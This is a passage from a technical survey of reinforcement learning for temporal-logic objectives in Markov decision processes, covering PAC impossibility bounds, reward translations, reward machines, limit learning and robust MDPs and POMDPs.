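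The two charging stations show why. In one possible world only the left station is safe, and in the other only the right one is. As long as there is no fire, a policy uses at least one station infinitely often, which almost surely causes a fire in the world where that station is dangerous. The policy's values in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so for ε < 1/2 no policy is ε-optimal in both.

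An algorithm that sees no fire in N tests can't tell the two worlds apart, so in at least one of them it returns a bad policy at least half the time. The probability of seeing no fire in N tests is at least (1 − δ)ᴺ. To keep its failure probability down to η, the algorithm therefore needs ½(1 − δ)ᴺ ≤ η, which means

N ≥ log(2η) / log(1 − δ)

For η = 0.1, this is about 1,600 tests if δ = 0.001 and 1.6 million if δ = 10⁻⁶. No N is large enough for every δ. Yang and colleagues derive the same bound for reaching a target, and it holds even if the algorithm can test any action in any state without first reaching that state.

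To extend the bound to every formula that isn't finitary, the proof uses a word that repeats some block forever and a detour that would change whether the formula holds, no matter how many repetitions come before it. For F a, the block contains no a and the detour visits a. The proof then constructs two MDPs in which a run repeats the block until a rare transition determines whether it takes the detour. The two actions have opposite effects on this transition, and these effects are swapped between the two MDPs.

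Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas. Yang and colleagues also tested several published learning algorithms, and all of them needed more samples as the rare transition became less likely.

### What restores a guarantee

One remedy is a known lower bound on the positive transition probabilities. If every such probability is at least 0.01, then 688 nights without a fire are enough to call a station safe, because a dangerous station would go that long without one with probability below 0.001. An algorithm can use the same test to learn which transitions in the MDP are possible. These transitions determine the accepting end components, which reduces the problem to reachability.

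It can also help to know how long the MDP takes to show its long-run behaviour. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses the ε-recurrence time, which is roughly how long a finite run must be to match, with high probability, what an infinite run would keep visiting. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in this time, the size of the MDP, 1/ε and 1/η.

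Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, bound the losses during learning. Their algorithm tries one policy per episode, and its regret after K episodes is the total shortfall of those policies from the optimal value. The regret grows only like √K, so the average shortfall tends to 0. In each episode, the algorithm follows the policy that would do best under the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data so far. It also gives each episode a deadline, because a run might otherwise go on forever without reaching the target or a bad state. For general LTL formulas, this method again needs a known lower bound on the transition probabilities to learn the graph.

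Changing the objective also works. PAC algorithms exist for finitary formulas and, according to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), for any computably continuous objective. Roughly, an objective is computably continuous if one can compute how many steps of a run determine its value to within ε. Discounted LTL has this property when every operator discounts. With λ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, always using the dangerous station has value 0.991 for G_λ ¬fire, so an algorithm that picks the wrong station loses less than 0.01, even though the robot still eventually starts a fire.

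### Why discounted rewards need the right discount factor

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a discounted sum of rewards, so many researchers translate formulas into rewards and then run a standard algorithm. A translation preserves optimality if every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Since the translation can't use the transition probabilities, it has to preserve optimality for all possible values of them.

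Suppose a robot can reach its target by a shortcut, which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks the robot, or by a lift, which arrives with probability q at each step. For F target, waiting for the lift is optimal because it succeeds with probability 1. Now give the robot a reward of 1 when it arrives and discount by γ per step. The shortcut is worth 0.9γ and the lift γq/(1 − γ(1 − q)), so the robot waits for the lift only if

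γ > (0.9 − q) / (0.9 − 0.9q)

γ has to be above 0.988 for q = 0.1, above 0.9989 for q = 0.01, and above 0.99989 for q = 0.001. Whatever γ the designer picks, the robot takes the shortcut if the lift is slow enough.

Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward preserves optimality for reachability, even if the reward depends on the whole history. A discounted sum depends almost entirely on the first steps, when a policy that will succeed very late can look exactly like one that never succeeds.

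At best, a translation works once γ is large enough. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives one for all of LTL. It uses the product of the MDP with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, and two discount factors. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts later rewards by γ_B, while all other states give no reward and discount by γ, which is much closer to 1.

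With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, a run that visits an accepting state every ten steps, starting immediately, earns a total reward of 0.92, while a run with only five such visits earns at most 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.05. As γ and γ_B tend to 1, γ_B more slowly, the value of each memoryless policy tends to the probability that it satisfies the formula. There are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so when γ is above some threshold, the one with the highest value is also the most likely to satisfy the formula. The threshold depends on the unknown probabilities, so in practice people choose a large γ without knowing whether it is large enough.

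*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) points out that discounted algorithms also become slow and unstable as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

### Average rewards and the petrol station

The long-run average reward per step doesn't penalise delay. For F target, we can give a reward of 1 at every step after the robot has reached the target and 0 before. A run that reaches the target then has average 1, however late it arrives, so a policy's expected average is its probability of success.

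Rewarding individual transitions doesn't work for every formula, though. The car that should visit a petrol station exactly once is an example. If each transition has a fixed reward and staying put has reward r, a car that visits the station once and then stays put forever has an average reward of r, because one trip doesn't affect the long-run average. A car that stays put from the start, and so never visits the station, also has an average of r. Therefore, if a correct policy maximises the average, so does a policy that is certain to fail. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* uses this example to show that, in general, no memoryless reward preserves optimality, even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities.

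A reward machine with three states solves the problem. Its states record whether the car has visited the station zero times, once, or more than once, and it gives a reward of 1 at each step while the count is one. The average reward is then 1 if the car succeeds and 0 if it doesn't.

The paper proves that such a machine exists for every ω-regular objective. Suppose at first that we know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The machine tracks the automaton's state, so it can detect when the run is in an accepting end component. Staying in such a component doesn't guarantee acceptance, so the machine uses accepting end components with exactly one action per state and gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the controller takes those actions. If the controller takes any other action there, the reward is 0 from then on. A run that is rewarded forever almost surely visits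 every state of such a component infinitely often and is therefore accepting.

If the possible transitions are unknown, the machine also records which ones have occurred so far. It selects its end components as if no other transitions were possible, and restarts whenever a new transition occurs. There are finitely many sets of transitions, so the machine is finite, but it may be exponentially large.

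The proof compares a policy's average reward with its probability of satisfying the objective:

- The average reward is never higher than the probability, because a run that earns an average of 1 is almost surely accepting.
- For every policy, some policy earns an average at least as high as the first policy's probability. It does the same until it reaches one of the chosen end components and then takes the prescribed actions.

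The two optimal values are therefore equal, and a policy within ε of the best average is also within ε of the best probability.

The machine has to read the states and actions of the MDP, not just their labels. Alur and colleagues had shown that no machine that reads only labels preserves optimality for GF b. If b occurs infinitely often but very rarely, such a machine gives almost the same average reward as if b had stopped occurring. The average reward can therefore be higher for a policy that with probability 0.999 produces b at every step than for one that is certain to produce b forever, but only once every million steps.

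### Learning in the limit

Average rewards don't have PAC algorithms either, since they can express safety. But an algorithm can still learn an optimal policy eventually. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* repeatedly runs a PAC algorithm for discounted rewards. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, and the permitted error and failure probability are 1/k and 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. Once the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the error is small enough, every successful round returns a policy with the best possible average. So with probability 1, every policy returned after some round is optimal. This answered a question that Alur and colleagues had left open.

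However, the algorithm can never detect whether it has reached that round. A bound that didn't depend on the transition probabilities would contradict the impossibility results.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* what determines when this happens, at least for reaching a target. In stage k, their algorithm assumes that every positive transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ and looks for a near-optimal policy. Once the assumption is correct, the policy it finds is within 1/2ᵏ of the optimum, with failure probability at most 1/2ᵏ. Once 1/2ᵏ is also smaller than the gap between the optimal value and the next best value of a deterministic memoryless policy, any deterministic memoryless policy within 1/2ᵏ of the optimum must be optimal.

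For the robot's task F b, the smallest positive probability is 0.1 and the gap is 0.8, so the guarantee starts at stage 4. If we didn't know the gap, we could use a general lower bound that Palasamudram and colleagues prove for rational probabilities:

(2D)^(−2|A|·|S|) · 2^(−2|S|)

Here, D is the largest common denominator of the probabilities of any one action. With 4 states, 5 actions and D = 10, the bound is below 10⁻⁵⁴, and we would have to wait until stage 181. The stages also get longer, and the number of simulations the proof uses in each stage can be exponential in the number of states.

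The algorithm seems to do much better in practice. On nine benchmarks, the learned policy's success probability settled at stage 2 in the median case. In the benchmark shown in detail, the upper and lower bounds on the value started to converge only around stage 16, so the algorithm had a good policy long before it could verify that the policy was good. These benchmarks may be easy, however. In one, the optimal probability is 0, so every policy is optimal.

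Under the earlier theorem, every policy from some round on is optimal, so Palasamudram and colleagues seem to understate the earlier algorithm when they say it guarantees only that the values converge. Their advance is that that round now depends on properties of the MDP rather than on discount factors, and that the algorithm has been implemented.

All these algorithms need to restart the MDP. Kazemi and colleagues' algorithm doesn't, but it works only for formulas φ that are equivalent to F φ, such as GF a, and for MDPs in which the controller can get from any state to any other, or nearly so. No finite prefix can violate such a formula, so the algorithm can learn from a single endless run. Even if the MDP is connected in this way, its product with an automaton may not be, because the automaton can get stuck after a bad start, so they use a reward machine that avoids this. The method wouldn't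 work for our robot, because its breakdowns are permanent.

### Planning for the worst case

Instead of learning the exact probabilities, a designer can accept that they are known only within bounds. A robust MDP gives each state s and action a a set of allowed distributions over next states. At every step, the controller picks an action, and then an adversarial environment picks a distribution from the set for that state and action. The value of a policy is its lowest probability of satisfying the formula against any environment. The optimal value is the supremum of these guarantees:

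sup over policies π, inf over environments τ, of Pr(φ under π and τ)

Suppose the robot's trip to A succeeds with probability between 0.85 and 0.95, and its trip to B with probability between 0.7 and 0.9. The optimal worst-case value of F a ∧ F b is then 0.85 · 0.7 = 0.595. If a second road to B worked with probability exactly 0.75, an optimal robust policy would take it, although the first road is better if its true probability is 0.8, the middle of its range. An optimal policy for a robust MDP has the best guarantee, but it may not be the best policy for the true probabilities.

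Robust planning doesn't solve the charging-station problem. After 10,000 nights without a fire at either station, the designer can be 95% confident that a given station's fire risk is below about 0.0003 per night. But that range still includes positive risks, and any positive risk gives G ¬fire the value 0. More data narrow the range but don't change this worst case. The designer has to know from some other source that a fire is impossible.

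A robust MDP is closely related to a stochastic game. If the allowed distributions form a polytope, each is a mixture of the polytope's corners, so we can model the environment as an opponent who chooses a corner. The game may be very large, though. If an action has 20 possible next states, each with probability between 0.04 and 0.06, the polytope has 184,756 corners.

*Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes each set of distributions by linear inequalities instead of building this game. It proves that, for parity objectives, both the controller and the environment have optimal policies that are deterministic and memoryless. The product construction extends the existence of optimal policies to every ω-regular objective.

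To compute the value, the controller's policy is first fixed, so that only the environment has choices. The next step is to find the end components in which the environment can violate the objective with probability 1. A linear program over expected visit counts then gives the environment's maximum probability of reaching one of them. If x(s) is the expected number of visits to s and f(s, s′) the expected number of moves from s to s′, the fractions f(s, s′)/x(s) must form an allowed distribution over the next state s′. Multiplying the inequalities that define the allowed distributions by x(s) makes them linear in x and f. This part takes polynomial time.

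The full algorithm is a form of policy iteration that evaluates the current policy in this way, then improves it either by switching to a better action or by using an earlier algorithm that finds where the controller can succeed with probability 1. That earlier algorithm, also from 2026, takes polynomial time for reachability and safety objectives and quasi-polynomial time (slightly more than polynomial) for parity objectives. In experiments, the new method scaled much better than building the game on two benchmarks whose actions have many possible outcomes. Building the game was faster on a third benchmark, whose actions have few possible outcomes.

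The environment in this model can change the probabilities between steps, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and the task is for two tosses to agree. Any fixed bias p gives probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 1/2. An environment that can choose a new bias after the first toss can make the tosses disagree every time, so the robust value is 0. This is still a correct lower bound for a coin with a fixed bias, but it's far too low.

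### When the state is hidden too

In a robust POMDP, the controller sees only observations, and the environment may or may not see the full state. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) proves that these models are equivalent to partially observable stochastic games, in which the players may not see the full state. Each problem can be translated into the other in polynomial time if the input lists the corners of every polytope, so known results about games, including the impossibility results, carry over in both directions.

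The table gives the results when the environment sees everything and the controller doesn't. "Sure" means that the objective holds on every possible run.

| Objective | Sure | Almost sure | Limit-sure | Value at least p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoid bad states | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| reach a target | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable |
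| visit good states infinitely often | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable |
| visit bad states only finitely often | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| any ω-regular objective | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

If the environment's view is also limited, two entries in the table change. Latha and colleagues list as open whether an algorithm can decide almost-sure success for reaching a target or for visiting good states infinitely often. If both sides see the full state, every problem in the table is decidable. Almost-sure safety and reachability take linear time, and comparing the value with a threshold is in NP ∩ coNP for every ω-regular objective.

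An ordinary POMDP is a robust POMDP in which each set contains a single distribution, so a robust POMDP may also have no optimal policy for reaching a target, as in the game with two doors and unreliable hints. The table shows that it can be impossible to tell limit-sure from almost-sure success.

For safety objectives, an optimal policy always exists, because the compactness argument for ordinary POMDPs still works when a policy's value is its worst case over all environments. However, this policy can't always be found, since no algorithm can decide whether its value is at least a given probability p.
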